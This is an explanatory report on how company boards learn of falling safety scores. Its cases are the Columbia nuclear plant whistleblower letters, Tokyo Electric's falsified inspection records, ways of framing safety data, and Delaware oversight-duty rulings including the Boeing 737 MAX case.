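After the accident, Alaska expanded its own inspections of its aircraft at Boeing's factories and checked new deliveries more thoroughly. It also reviewed Boeing's quality controls and began monitoring its improvement plans. Part 5 does not require Alaska's managers to pass the results to their board, but directors can ask for them. The number of defects that Alaska's inspectors find on each new aircraft would also be useful to Boeing's directors, because the inspectors do not answer to Boeing's managers.

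## When a falling score does not reach the board

Directors can use an outside safety score only if someone passes it to them. When a bad score does not reach the board, critics tend to say that managers hid it, while managers tend to blame poor communication. The board papers may look the same in either case, but an honest mistake calls for a different remedy than a deliberate omission.

### Withholding and its innocent lookalikes

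Suppose a nuclear company's chief executive learns on 1 March that its reactor has dropped into the bottom quartile of the INPO index, the score out of 100 that US operators use to compare their plants. The board meets on 20 March, and nobody mentions the drop.

The chief executive may be withholding the score, meaning that he knows the board needs or expects it and deliberately keeps it back. He could do this without lying, by talking only about the measures that improved.

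A falling score may instead reach the board late. For example, staff who want to check the figure may miss the deadline for the March papers and report it in May. If the directors set the chief executive's bonus in April, they do so without the figure. A delay can also be deliberate, which makes it a form of temporary withholding.

Filtering happens when successive layers of staff shorten or soften a report until the important fact is gone, although none of them means to keep it from the board. For example, an analyst writes "bottom quartile", her manager changes this to "below the industry median", and head office changes it to "opportunities for improvement". The losses compound, so if each of four layers passes on 80% of bad news and 95% of good news, the board will hear 41% of the bad news (0.8⁴) and 81% of the good (0.95⁴).

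Another possibility is that managers would have given the directors the index on request, but the directors never asked for it and never told managers which changes to report or how quickly.

These explanations can overlap. A board that doesn't ask makes withholding easier, and a filtered report is often a late one too. Investigators can still look for evidence that favours one over another:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
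|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Someone who knew the score removed it from a draft, told staff not to mention it, or gave a director a false answer | The same person gave directors the score by another route |
| Delay | Dated records show that the company had the score well before the board did | The company itself received the score late |
| Filtering | Successive drafts become shorter or milder, and several people made the changes | One person made the decisive change |
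| Failure to ask | The minutes record no questions on the subject, and no rule says when managers must report a change | Directors asked and got an incomplete answer |

Drafts and emails are more useful than the final board paper for finding out why a falling score did not reach the board, because the final paper shows only what directors received. Even a draft can be ambiguous, since people cut sentences for many reasons.

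A board can also check whether bad news takes longer to reach it than good news. Suppose a plant has changed quartile ten times, five up and five down, and the five longest delays in telling the board all followed a fall. If the direction of the change had no effect on the delay, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. The pattern would give directors a reason to ask for the emails, but it would not prove that managers withheld the news, because they may honestly take longer to check a bad figure than a good one.

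### What the Columbia employees alleged

A dispute at the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant near Richland in Washington State, shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Its operator, Energy Northwest, is a public corporation that sells power at cost to public utilities, according to Oregon Business' *Nuclear plant faces review*. Its board of directors has a member from each of its utilities, and its executive board has 11 members.

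In 2010, INPO rated Columbia one of the two US plants most in need of improvement. INPO briefed the company on a Friday, and a new chief executive told employees the following Monday, according to SEJ's *Washington State Nuclear Plant Scores Low in Reliability*. Most of the problems dated from 2009, before he arrived. The plant then moved up the index and briefly reached the top quartile.

In January 2016, people who described themselves as employees sent board members an anonymous letter, and more letters followed in April and August. The writers alleged that the plant had fallen back into the bottom quartile in 2015 and that managers had kept this from the executive board. Johnson's *Whistleblower Letter Undercuts Nuclear Plant Managers’ Credibility* quotes a local newspaper's account of the first letter. OpEdNews, an opinion site, relays the same newspaper's report on the April letter.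 The August letter, *Current Columbia Generating Station performance compared to the commercial nuclear industry* (2016), is available in full. The following table gives only the letter writers' account. A higher rank number is worse, and with 99 reactors the bottom quartile starts at about 75th.

| Date | Columbia's position | What the executive board heard |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | In the bottom 25 from the end of the month | – |
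| August 2015 | 91st, and an email of 18 August told a senior plant executive that Columbia was in the bottom quartile | Nothing about the fall when it set managers' pay |
| September 2015 | 85th | Third quartile |
| October 2015 | – | A report prepared for the board still gave the third quartile |
| December 2015 | 88th | Bottom quartile |
| Early 2016 | 86th, with 81.2 points out of 100 | – |

The ranks vary from letter to letter, but all are in the bottom quartile, so the differences do not affect the main allegation. If the dates are right, the board learned of the fall in the score 15 to 19 weeks after the email.

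Some of that time could in principle have been ordinary lag. In August 2016, the letter writers could give a rank only for the end of March because INPO had not yet updated the ranking, although they already had a newer score of 80.7. A director who wants to know whether managers were slow should count from the day the company received its rank, not from the end of the period the rank covers. The alleged email would show that the company had its rank by 18 August.

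The index includes electricity production, so the fall did not necessarily mean that the reactor had become dangerous. Columbia had lost output during a refuelling shutdown that overran, and then ran at reduced power for several weeks while workers repaired a stuck valve. The NRC found no safety or security issue above very low significance at the plant in 2015, after about 6,000 hours of inspection and review, and planned no extra inspections. Managers could therefore have truthfully told the board that the regulator was satisfied.

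But if the April letter was right, Columbia's problems went beyond lost production. The letter ranked the plant 97th out of 99 for equipment reliability and third worst among boiling water reactors for radiation exposure. Directors would want to know about both, even if neither breached a regulation.

### The struck-out paragraph

The letter writers' most striking evidence was a marked-up copy of the chief executive's talking points for his opening remarks to the governing boards in September 2015. According to the August letter, a staff member wrote the draft and the chief executive edited it. The copy shows his additions and deletions, and the letter writers added an arrow pointing to a deleted paragraph, which stated that Columbia had dropped into the bottom quartile.

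If the document is what they say it is, it largely rules out filtering as an explanation for this omission, because the staff member stated the fact plainly and one senior person removed it. It would also show that the chief executive knew in September that the score had fallen, whether or not he had known in August.

It is weaker evidence that he meant to keep the fact from the board. He may have said more at the meeting than his talking points contained. He may also have expected another executive to cover the ranking in the presentation that followed, since according to the notes it would describe plans to regain top-quartile performance.

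The edited notes also contained bad news. They listed radiation exposure, equipment reliability and the work of temporary staff as areas that still needed a lot of attention, and named refuelling shutdowns as a main reason the plant was not in the top quartile. A director would have understood that Columbia was no longer among the best plants. But a plant outside the top quartile can rank anywhere from just above average to last, and the notes left out the most important fact, which was where in that range Columbia fell.

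Board members had also questioned the month before whether the plant belonged in the fourth phase of its improvement programme, and the chief executive replied in the notes that it did. At least some members therefore had doubts about the plant's progress, and being told its position in the industry would have helped them much more than an assurance about phases.

### What managers and investigators said

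The chief executive denied hiding anything. According to Johnson, who directed a campaign to close the plant, the chief executive told the executive board in January 2016 that he and his staff had communicated the decline differently and, in hindsight, had perhaps not explained it well enough. Johnson also reports that many board members were sceptical. King reported for regional public radio, in *Investigation Studies Performance Of Northwest's Only Commercial Nuclear Reactor*, that the company also maintained the reactor was operating safely.

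The executive board formed a committee and hired the law firm Pillsbury to investigate. Its team, which included a former NRC commissioner, interviewed about 40 people and reviewed hundreds of documents before presenting preliminary results in March 2016. The lawyers concluded that senior plant managers had been open with their data overall and had not rigged safety figures. They found no support for the allegation that managers had put keeping the plant running above everything else. But some of the information given to the board was confusing, insufficient or late.

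The investigators found one clear delay in reporting an injury. A contractor's employee fell and needed treatment at a hospital in Seattle, but managers did not immediately tell the board or the workforce. They also did not correctly reset the clock that counted time since the last accident.

Pillsbury's report followed in June. According to the August letter, which quotes it, the firm found "inconsistent communication" about Columbia's performance. It also found that the chief nuclear officer "failed to ensure accurate threshold information was used" in presentations to the executive board. But it found no deception. The letter writers rejected that conclusion, so they had no reason to overstate how far the report cleared the managers.

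The finding about thresholds suggests how a board could be told the wrong quartile without anyone changing a score. Suppose a reactor scores 84, and the presentation uses an old boundary of 82 between the third and bottom quartiles. The reactor will appear in the third quartile even if improvements at other plants have raised the boundary to 86. An outdated boundary would be an innocent explanation for what the board allegedly heard in September and October. That explanation is less convincing if the person who approved the presentation had already received the correct quartile by email, as the letter writers implied. OpEdNews does not identify the executive who received the email of 18 August.

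The letter writers questioned the investigation's independence, saying the executive board's own nuclear expert had managed it after presiding over the decline in performance. Their other main objection was that Pillsbury had ignored the marked-up talking points. They accused the board of paying the firm to "whitewash or at least minimize" what senior managers had done.

The objection about independence has some force even if nobody influenced the lawyers, because one question was whether their client, the executive board, had asked for the right information. King reports in *Expanded Investigation Into Safety Culture Likely At Columbia Generating Station* that the board had paid $150,000 for the work by early 2016. Still, the lawyers criticized the board as well as managers. They told it to make clear what it expected to hear and how soon, which implies that it had not done so before.

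The more serious objection is that the investigation found no deception without explaining the talking points, which were the most direct evidence of a deliberate omission. Perhaps the chief executive had a good reason for the deletion, or the board heard the ranking later in the same meeting. A finding that addressed the talking points would have been much more persuasive, whatever its conclusion.

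Delay is the best-supported explanation. Both sides agree that communication with the board was poor, and the investigators found that some of it came too late. The deleted paragraph makes it reasonable to suspect that information was withheld, but Pillsbury's investigation did not establish this. The slides from the September meeting and a record of who checked them would be the best evidence to settle the question.

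It is less clear what the board changed. Pillsbury recommended that managers simplify their performance data and present them consistently, because the NRC and INPO use different thresholds and mixing them could seem misleading. The board's chairman said some mid-course corrections were likely. The board extended the investigation to cover employees' fear of retaliation and addressed the findings at a meeting for all staff. These steps show that the board took the complaint seriously, but not that it adopted a rule for reporting the next fall in the index.

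The letter writers said in August that colleagues were discussing who they were and how to punish them. Another anonymous letter, dated April 2017, contained a complaint that the plant was still in the lowest quartile, according to *Whistle-blower communications from inside the Columbia Generating Station*, a list on a campaign group's website.

A simple rule could prevent much of this argument by requiring managers to send every director INPO's own table, with the quartile boundaries and the previous position, within, say, ten days of receiving it. Directors would not have to rely on anyone's talking points, and they would easily notice if the table was missing. INPO's confidentiality rule would not prevent managers from sending the table.

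### Bonuses as a motive

According to the August letter, the chief executive and the chief nuclear officer "purposely deceived the board" when it was setting their pay, and managers got raises as performance slipped. Pay is a plausible motive, but a pay review is not evidence of deception, because honest executives have them too.

The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a delay of 15 to 19 weeks that began at a random point in the year would have about a one in three chance of covering an annual pay decision. The August letter also gives only the month of the decision. If the board settled pay on 10 August, the email of 18 August could not show that either executive knew about the fall when the board decided. If the board settled pay on 25 August and one of them had received the email, it would be much more damaging.

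Columbia had faced a similar question a decade earlier. On 14 June 2005, one of its service water pumps failed because the shaft had cracked at the couplings. Staff repaired it, but a second pump might have had the same weakness. Managers restarted the plant before determining the second pump's condition, and some people alleged that they did so because incentive payments were at stake.

The executive board received two anonymous letters and hired two outside firms to examine whether bonuses tied to the plant's performance measures had unduly influenced senior managers' decisions. In *Closure of Assigned Concerns for Allegation-RIV-2005-A-0164 and RIV-2005-A-0165*, a memo for the NRC, Johnson (2006) judged the firms' work sufficiently independent of the people in question, even though the company had paid for it.

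The outcome was favourable to management, but the memo gives no explicit finding on whether bonuses had affected the restart. The outside reviewers found the work environment healthy overall. Two engineers thought their treatment at work, including their raises, might be connected with their views on the pump. Several others who had opposed the restart disagreed and said managers welcomed open discussion. The NRC's inspector did not substantiate a separate claim that managers were looking for a scapegoat.

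An engineering firm later assessed the second pump and concluded that it would have worked in an emergency. That is reassuring about the plant but is little evidence of the managers' motives, because a decision made for a bad reason can still turn out well. To test whether bonuses influenced the managers, the reviewers would have needed to know how much each one stood to lose if the plant stayed shut, and whether those with more to lose had argued harder for a restart.

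A board can reduce the problem without establishing executives' motives. It can refuse to set bonuses until it has the latest score directly from INPO, and reserve the right to revise the bonuses if an older figure turns out to be wrong. Executives would then gain nothing from a delay of a few weeks. They would still be tempted to restart a plant too early, because a bonus for output rewards the restart itself.

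### Tokyo Electric, where the records were false

An investigation established deliberate concealment at Tokyo Electric Power Company, Japan's largest electricity company, though none did at Columbia. In August 2002, Japan's nuclear safety agency announced that it suspected the company of falsifying inspection records in 29 cases, dating back to the 1980s. Many of the cases involved cracks in equipment inside its reactors, including the shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. The company admitted that staff had falsified records.

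Further disclosures that autumn showed that staff at the Fukushima Daiichi plant had pumped air into a reactor's containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material, during tests in 1991 and 1992 to make its leak rate look lower than it was. By April 2003, Tokyo Electric had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

Tokyo Electric's president and chairman resigned, along with a vice-president and two of their predecessors who had stayed on as advisers. Resigning was a way of accepting responsibility and does not show that these men had known. The company's own inquiry found that managers at the plants and in the nuclear division at head office had known, but it did not find that the president or chairman had taken part. That finding deserves some caution because the company was investigating itself, and in 2007 it disclosed many more falsified records and unreported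 incidents that the inquiry had missed.

If the inquiry was right about the top executives, most of the board was misled in the same way the regulator was. The directors could have asked for every inspection report, received them all on time, and still believed that the equipment was sound. At Columbia, by contrast, INPO had an accurate score throughout, and a director could have learned the plant's position by asking to see INPO's own figures.

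Tokyo Electric's directors would have needed to hear from someone who had seen the cracks. An inspector who had seen them while working at the plants for General Electric, a contractor, wrote to the Japanese government in July 2000, two years before the agency's announcement. As at Peach Bottom, where General Electric's engineers reported the sleeping operators, the warning came from a contractor's staff and went to the authorities instead of the board. To hear such warnings sooner, directors could meet the contractors who inspect their plants, without managers in the room, and compare what the contractors say with the company's records.

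## How a falling score can be made to look acceptable

True figures can mislead directors, as can false ones such as the inspection records that Tokyo Electric staff falsified. Framing means presenting true figures so that a decline is hard to see. For example, a chief executive can average a bad score with good ones, and so technically report it instead of withholding it.

Every board paper leaves out most of the data, so directors need a way to tell framing from honest summarising. The best test is whether they would decide differently if they saw the full series, meaning every value over the period, measured the same way throughout. Rounding 2.04 releases a month to 2 would not change their decision. Writing "within target" when monthly releases have tripled is framing if the monthly counts would have led the directors to refuse a cut in the maintenance budget. The test does not depend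 on motive, so a manager can fail it by filling in a template that someone else designed.

### Totals and averages

Suppose a company gives each plant a score out of 100. Safety has a weight of 20%, while output, cost and delivery share the other 80%. Both parts stand at 90. Over the next year safety falls to 70 and the rest rises to 92.5:

Before: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 90 = 90

After: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 92.5 = 88

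The board sees a high score that has fallen by two points, because the fall in safety took four points off the total and the other improvements added two. If the other scores had risen to 95, the total would not have changed. If the company colours any score of 85 or more green, safety could fall from 90 to 65 with everything else unchanged, and the plant would still be green.

A director can expose this by asking for a table of each component's weight and its values for last year and this year. The safety component may itself be an average, so it also helps to ask which single measure fell the most. The same questions apply to the INPO index, because it combines electricity output with measures of safety.

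A total can also mislead when it counts cut fingers and explosions together. *Safewash! Risk attenuation and the (Mis)reporting of corporate safety performance to investors* examined 239 annual reports that Australia's 50 largest listed companies issued between 1997 and 2009. It concluded that the reports' injury measures mostly reflected frequent, minor injuries, which hid the severe ones. The reports were for investors, so they don't show what the companies' directors received.

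Averaging over a long period can also hide a recent rise. Suppose a plant has two releases a month for nine months, then four, five and six in the next three. The twelve-month average is 2.75 (33 ÷ 12), but the average for the last three months is 5, and the latest month is three times the old level. If the indicator turns amber at 3, the board still sees green. If releases stay at six a month, the average will pass 3 the next month but take eleven months to reach 6.

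Managers have good reason to use averages, because monthly counts vary by chance. But chance is a poor explanation here, because if the true rate were still two a month, only about one three-month period in 700 would have 15 or more releases. The OECD asks senior leaders whether their indicators include information on dangerous trends. A director can get this information by asking for two years of monthly counts, with the average drawn on the same graph.

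A control chart adds limits that mark the range chance would normally produce, usually three standard deviations either side of the mean. Under the Poisson model, a mean of 2 gives an upper limit of about 6.2 (2 + 3√2), so even the month with six releases would not cross it. Many users therefore add a second rule that also counts it as a signal when two months out of three are more than two standard deviations above the mean (above about 4.8 here). This rule would produce a signal in the final month.

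### Thresholds and denominators

A colour depends on a threshold as well as a result, so managers can change it without changing anything at the plant. In this example, amber starts at 5% until managers raise it to 10% before the third quarter:

| Quarter | Safety-critical maintenance overdue | Colour the board sees | Colour under the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | Green | Green |
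| Second | 6% | Amber | Amber |
| Third | 8% | Green | Amber |

The backlog has doubled since the first quarter, but the board sees an improvement since the second quarter. A director should ask when the threshold last changed, who approved the change, and what colour this quarter's rating would have been under the old threshold.

Managers can have honest reasons for changing a threshold. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a comparison of eight Australian public hospitals, found that many interviewees worried about red and orange flags set off by unrealistic targets. One complained that ordinary random variation could alarm the board. A manager with a good case for a new threshold can also apply it to the earlier quarters. All three quarters in the table would then be green, and the directors would at least see that the colour had not improved. An error in a threshold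 can have the same effect as a deliberate change. The investigators at Energy Northwest blamed inaccurate threshold information and did not find any deception.

A rate can also fall because its denominator grows. In one year at the invented chemical plant, 12 of 80 relief valves fail their tests, or 15%. The next year the company opens a new unit with 120 new valves, all of which pass, while 16 of the original 80 fail. The overall failure rate drops to 8% (16 ÷ 200), so managers can truthfully report that it has almost halved, even though the rate among the original valves has risen to 20%.

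A board can detect this by asking for the numerator and denominator behind any percentage, and for this year's rate for the equipment that was also counted last year. It can ask the same questions about injury and release rates when a construction project has added hours to the total.

### A record score near the bottom of the table

A plant's rank on the INPO index can fall even when its score holds steady or rises, so a board paper that gives only the score can make a drop in rank look like good news. For example, a plant's score could rise from 84 to 86, its best ever, while its rank falls from 40th to 78th out of 95. Directors should ask for the plant's rank, the number of plants ranked, and the median score.

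Board papers often leave out comparisons with other organisations that appear in outside bodies' reports. In the Australian hospitals, there was little evidence that boards regularly saw how their hospital compared with others. When external reports contained such comparisons, staff often showed the hospital's figures only against a government target or as a trend over time.

Directors who cannot compare their service with others may assume that it is doing well. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* describes a 2012 survey of hospital boards in the Australian state of Victoria. Virtually all respondents believed that the safety and quality of care at their own service was at least as good as at the typical Victorian service. Duckett calls this a mathematical impossibility, which is slightly too strong, since the services could in principle be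 equally good, and the boards of better ones may have been more likely to reply. But he is probably right that many directors did not know how their service compared with others.

Some evidence links comparisons with national benchmarks to better results. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 survey of 490 US hospitals. Hospitals whose boards used a dashboard with national benchmarks scored above 80% on measures of how they treated patients, while the others scored below 80%. The hospitals with these dashboards also had lower scores for patient deaths (under 6.5, compared with more than 7). The dashboards may not have caused these differences, because a well-run hospital is likely to have both good care and a good dashboard.

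### When the board gets a plan instead of a result

Managers who report a bad result usually add a plan to fix it, and by the next meeting they may report progress on the plan instead of the result. Suppose a plant has 120 overdue repairs in March and managers promise to clear ten a month. By June they have hired a contractor, bought scheduling software and completed nine of the plan's ten milestones. The board paper describes the plan as "90% complete" but doesn't give the number of repairs still overdue.

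| Month | Overdue repairs planned | Overdue repairs still open |
|---|---|---|
| March | 120 | 120 |
| April | 110 | 130 |
| May | 100 | 140 |
| June | 90 | 150 |

Directors need the information in the last column, which they can also get by asking what is different at the plant because of the plan. The OECD expects leaders to review progress against safety improvement plans at each site and for the whole company.

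In the survey of US hospitals, those that told their boards about corrective action after harmful events did not perform significantly better than the others. This weakly suggests that reports about remedies are less useful than they seem, but it may only mean that hospitals with more harmful events had more corrective action to report.

### What researchers have found in board papers

English hospitals publish their board papers, so researchers know more about these than about the board papers of most chemical or nuclear companies. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) counted 6,287 charts in 40 papers from 20 hospitals, an average of 157 per paper. One hospital's two papers had 643 and 687 charts, none of which were control charts.

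Only 7% of the charts in the sample were control charts. Three quarters showed change over time without comparing groups, such as one hospital with another, so a director could not have used them to spot a fall in rank. In an earlier study of 30 hospitals, which Kudrna and colleagues cite, 12% of 589 charts were control charts, and 14 of the 30 papers had none.

Hospitals that monitor the same hazards differ in how much data they show. *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards* (Kuznetsova, Frits and colleagues, 2021) compared the patient safety dashboards of ten hospitals. The dashboards had an average of 28 measures, ranging from seven to 84, and differed in their use of targets, trends and benchmarks. Some of the Australian board dashboards showed less than 12 months of data, which is too little to compare this winter with the last one.

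Hospitals are an imperfect guide to chemical plants and reactors because they have many more harmful events to count, so a chart of their results will usually show a real decline sooner. But if hospital boards often lack the charts they need, there is little reason to assume that boards with less data do better.

It is less certain that better board papers make a workplace safer. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, reviewed 49 sources from a search that ended in May 2017. Of these, 28 were mainly empirical, 16 contained only recommendations, and five made recommendations that went far beyond their data. No study measured how much boards affect safety or tested how they do it.

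Many of those recommendations concern what reports should contain, such as trends, details of major risks, comparisons with similar industries, and a close look at a different business unit each month. The monthly close look helps counter framing because directors see individual units' results as well as the company-wide average. But the review also shows why directors' confidence in their own oversight is weak evidence that it works. In a Canadian study, 90% of the members of boards' health and safety committees were convinced that the committees strongly improved safety, but the study found no conclusive evidence that they did.

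Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review by the research organisation RAND Europe, covers 80 studies published between 2015 and 2025. It links several activities of senior managers, including monitoring safety indicators, with lower injury rates and a stronger safety culture. But most of the studies are correlational, and the review concentrates on senior managers rather than non-executive directors. The case for better board papers therefore still rests mostly on accident investigations and on the argument that directors cannot respond to a decline they don't know about.

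### How bad news changes on the way up

Filtering data as it moves up a company can make a problem look less serious, even if nobody intends it to. At the plant with rising releases, an engineer might report "six this month", the division might pass on the twelve-month average of 2.75, and head office might show that average as a green square.

People also tend to make the news they pass on sound better than it is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a study of the records of 56 experienced software project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. It adds that many employees put a positive spin on whatever they report to senior management. The percentage may not apply to a refinery, because software projects rarely cause deaths. But a plant manager is in much the same position as a project manager, because both report on results they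 are responsible for.

Boards can encourage this by how they receive bad news. HSE's *Exploring the relationships between corporate governance and safety* (2023), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, reviewed ten major failures, including Texas City, Fukushima, the loss of two space shuttles and deaths in two English maternity services. One recurring theme was a "demand for positivity", in which boards became unreceptive to bad news, often without openly refusing it. Another was cherry-picking data to fit a decision that favoured production, often against technical experts' advice. At the East Kent maternity service, board members were "angry and hurt" by criticism, and the board tried to discredit feedback such as staff surveys.

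HSE reviewed only organisations that had already failed, so its review can't show how much these habits raise the risk of an accident. HSE thought that other organisations probably have them too. The habits may have gone unnoticed there because investigators never read the files.

Directors can also make reporting worse by how they ask questions. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found that in some projects, teams thought auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which deepened the distrust. A director who assumes every average is meant to mislead could start the same cycle at a plant.

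### What a fair summary must keep

Managers accused of framing the data may reply, with some justification, that directors cannot read it raw. Few part-time directors could make sense of a plant's maintenance database, and some would mistake ordinary variation for a crisis. The hospital board that received 687 charts was probably no better informed than one that received 20 good ones.

But directors and staff can learn to use better charts quickly. Kudrna and colleagues studied a training programme that took about 90 minutes for board members and one working day for analysts and other staff. In the ten hospitals that took part, the share of control charts in board papers rose from 7% to 21%, though one hospital went from none to 72% and two still had none. In ten similar hospitals without the training, the share rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. The trained hospitals had signed up rather than being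 assigned at random, so they may have been keener to improve. The study did not test whether directors made better decisions.

A fair summary must keep whatever would change the directors' decision, and a few sentences can be enough. For the relief valves, a manager could write: "Of the 80 older valves, 16 failed this year, up from 12. The design allows for fewer than one. None of the 120 new valves failed. We have repaired five of the 16." A director with no engineering background could see from this that the older valves are getting worse, the problem is serious, and most of the failed valves still need repair. The summary omits hundreds of readings, none of which would change those conclusions.

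Words and numbers are not always enough for a board to understand a risk. *How to engage boards in safety*, an article on a company director's website, describes a board that struggled to understand the risk of a technical task from the description in its monthly report. At the next meeting, a safety specialist showed a video of an employee doing the work, and the directors had a much better discussion of how to make it safer.

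A board can prevent much of the favourable framing by agreeing the definition, period, comparison group and threshold before the results arrive. Otherwise managers can see the results and then choose the most flattering comparison. Suppose nothing has changed at a plant and managers can compare this month with last month, last quarter, last year or the industry. If the four comparisons were independent and each was equally likely to look better or worse, at least one would look better 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Real comparisons overlap, so the figure would be lower, but managers would still usually have a favourable one to report.

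Directors can then check the summaries by asking for the full series behind a few indicators, chosen at random at each meeting. If a board receives 20 indicators and checks two at each of six meetings a year, it has a 47% chance of checking any particular one within the year (1 − 0.9⁶). Managers would not know in advance which indicators the board will pick, and they would have less reason to take a random request as an accusation.

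## What the law requires directors to know

The law does not require most of the checks described so far. The legal minimum depends on where a company is incorporated. Many of the largest American companies, including Boeing, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide how much their directors must do to stay informed, even if their factories are elsewhere.

Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to passengers or people who live near a plant. In an oversight case, shareholders argue that directors should repay the company for the fines, lost sales and other costs of a disaster.

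### Two ways to breach the oversight duty

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that had to pay about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement without finding anyone liable. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reasonable reporting system exists. He also called the claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

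*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) sets out how later cases built on this. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Ignoring a red flag raised through the system is a breach of the second kind.

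For years, courts dismissed most of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that sickened eight people, three of whom died, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026). The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had passed on some favourable information but not the important reports that contradicted it.

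The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, and that the board had to make an effort to monitor it. Complying with food regulations did not count as that effort, because regulators do not usually aim routine requirements at the board. Directors can design the monitoring system to suit their company.

### Why carelessness is not enough

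Delaware law treats a breach of the oversight duty as disloyalty rather than carelessness, so shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job.

Suppose the directors of the invented chemical plant receive a paper reporting that 12 of 80 relief valves stuck shut. A director who thinks 15% is an ordinary failure rate is mistaken, and one who skims the page may be negligent. Even gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, would not be enough for an oversight claim. But a director acts in bad faith if she understands that a vessel could burst, knows the board should respond, and keeps quiet to protect the quarter's profit. A director who never opens her papers may also be acting in bad faith if she knows she is neglecting her duty.

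The distinction matters in practice because Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

Shareholders also face a procedural barrier, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take it over if they show that the directors can't judge it impartially, usually because a majority of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must show this with specific facts before they can question any witnesses. They may inspect company records first, and shareholders in the case over the 737 MAX crashes obtained more than 44,100 documents this way.

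Both Boeing rulings came at this early stage, when a judge accepts well-supported allegations as true. Neither followed a trial, and neither found any director liable.

### What Boeing's directors heard before and after the first crash

According to the shareholders' allegations and the board papers they obtained, none of the five committees on Boeing's board had responsibility for aircraft safety. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" aircraft safety. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal review group that had no link to the directors. Several U.S. airlines did have board safety committees.

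In August 2011, Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, a version of the existing 737 with larger engines. Three people who attended the meeting said no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The engines' position tended to tilt the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could force the aircraft into a dive.

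| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 5 November 2018 | The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sends directors a half-page email that calls the fleet safe and does not mention MCAS |
| 13 November 2018 | Muilenburg tells directors that a newspaper was wrong to report that Boeing had withheld information about the software |
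| 23 November 2018 | Directors hold their first call about the crash. Attendance is optional, and there are no minutes |
| 16–17 December 2018 | The board's agenda allots five minutes to a legal memo that includes the crash |
| 24–25 February 2019 | The board decides to delay any investigation of its own, probably until regulators finish theirs |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
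| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft, and Muilenburg tells directors that he has added safety measures to his monthly report |
| 28–29 April 2019 | The board spends about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX and critically examines MCAS for the first time |

The safety measures Muilenburg added were lost workday cases, recordable injuries and near misses. The board had also seen workplace injury statistics before the crashes. The directors' safety figures were mainly about accidents to workers, as they were at BP before the Texas City explosion.

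The February decision shows how a missing risk estimate can affect a board's judgment. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have a fatal crash from this cause every two to three years on average. Boeing's assessment was consistent with that, but managers did not brief the directors on the risk. Under the Poisson model used earlier, the chance of at least one more such crash in the 132 days that separated the two accidents was between 11% and 17% (1 − e^(−0.36/3) and 1 − e^(−0.36/2)). Directors could have asked for this estimate without understanding the software, and would have found it hard to support a delay after hearing it.

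### The 2021 ruling

Boeing's lawyers argued that the board had a system for monitoring safety. The audit committee reviewed the company's main risks every year, directors toured factories, and managers updated them on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. At the hearing, one lawyer said that managers raised the safety issues they thought deserved the board's attention, but he could not point to any written rule requiring them to do so.

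On 7 September 2021, Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed. The audit committee had concentrated on financial and production risks, and the board had followed the certification mainly to judge when the company could sell the aircraft. Under *Marchand*, a board may not leave it to managers to decide when it hears about safety. Zurn also found that, even if the board had a reporting system, it had ignored the Lion Air crash, a red flag that directors could read about in the newspapers.

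Zurn found evidence of bad faith in the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, he had begun every board meeting with product safety, before any discussion of money. Zurn took this as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The evidence is awkward because Collins helped the case against his own board by pressing for a safety review. It is also stronger evidence of what directors understood in March 2019 than of what they knew before the first crash.

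The statements that David Calhoun, then the lead director, made to newspapers were more damaging. He said that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn wrote that these statements were false and showed Calhoun knew what the board should have done.

She also dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue them. She dismissed the challenge to the board's decision to let Muilenburg leave with about $38.6 million in share awards, since the directors might reasonably have wanted to avoid a public fight with him.

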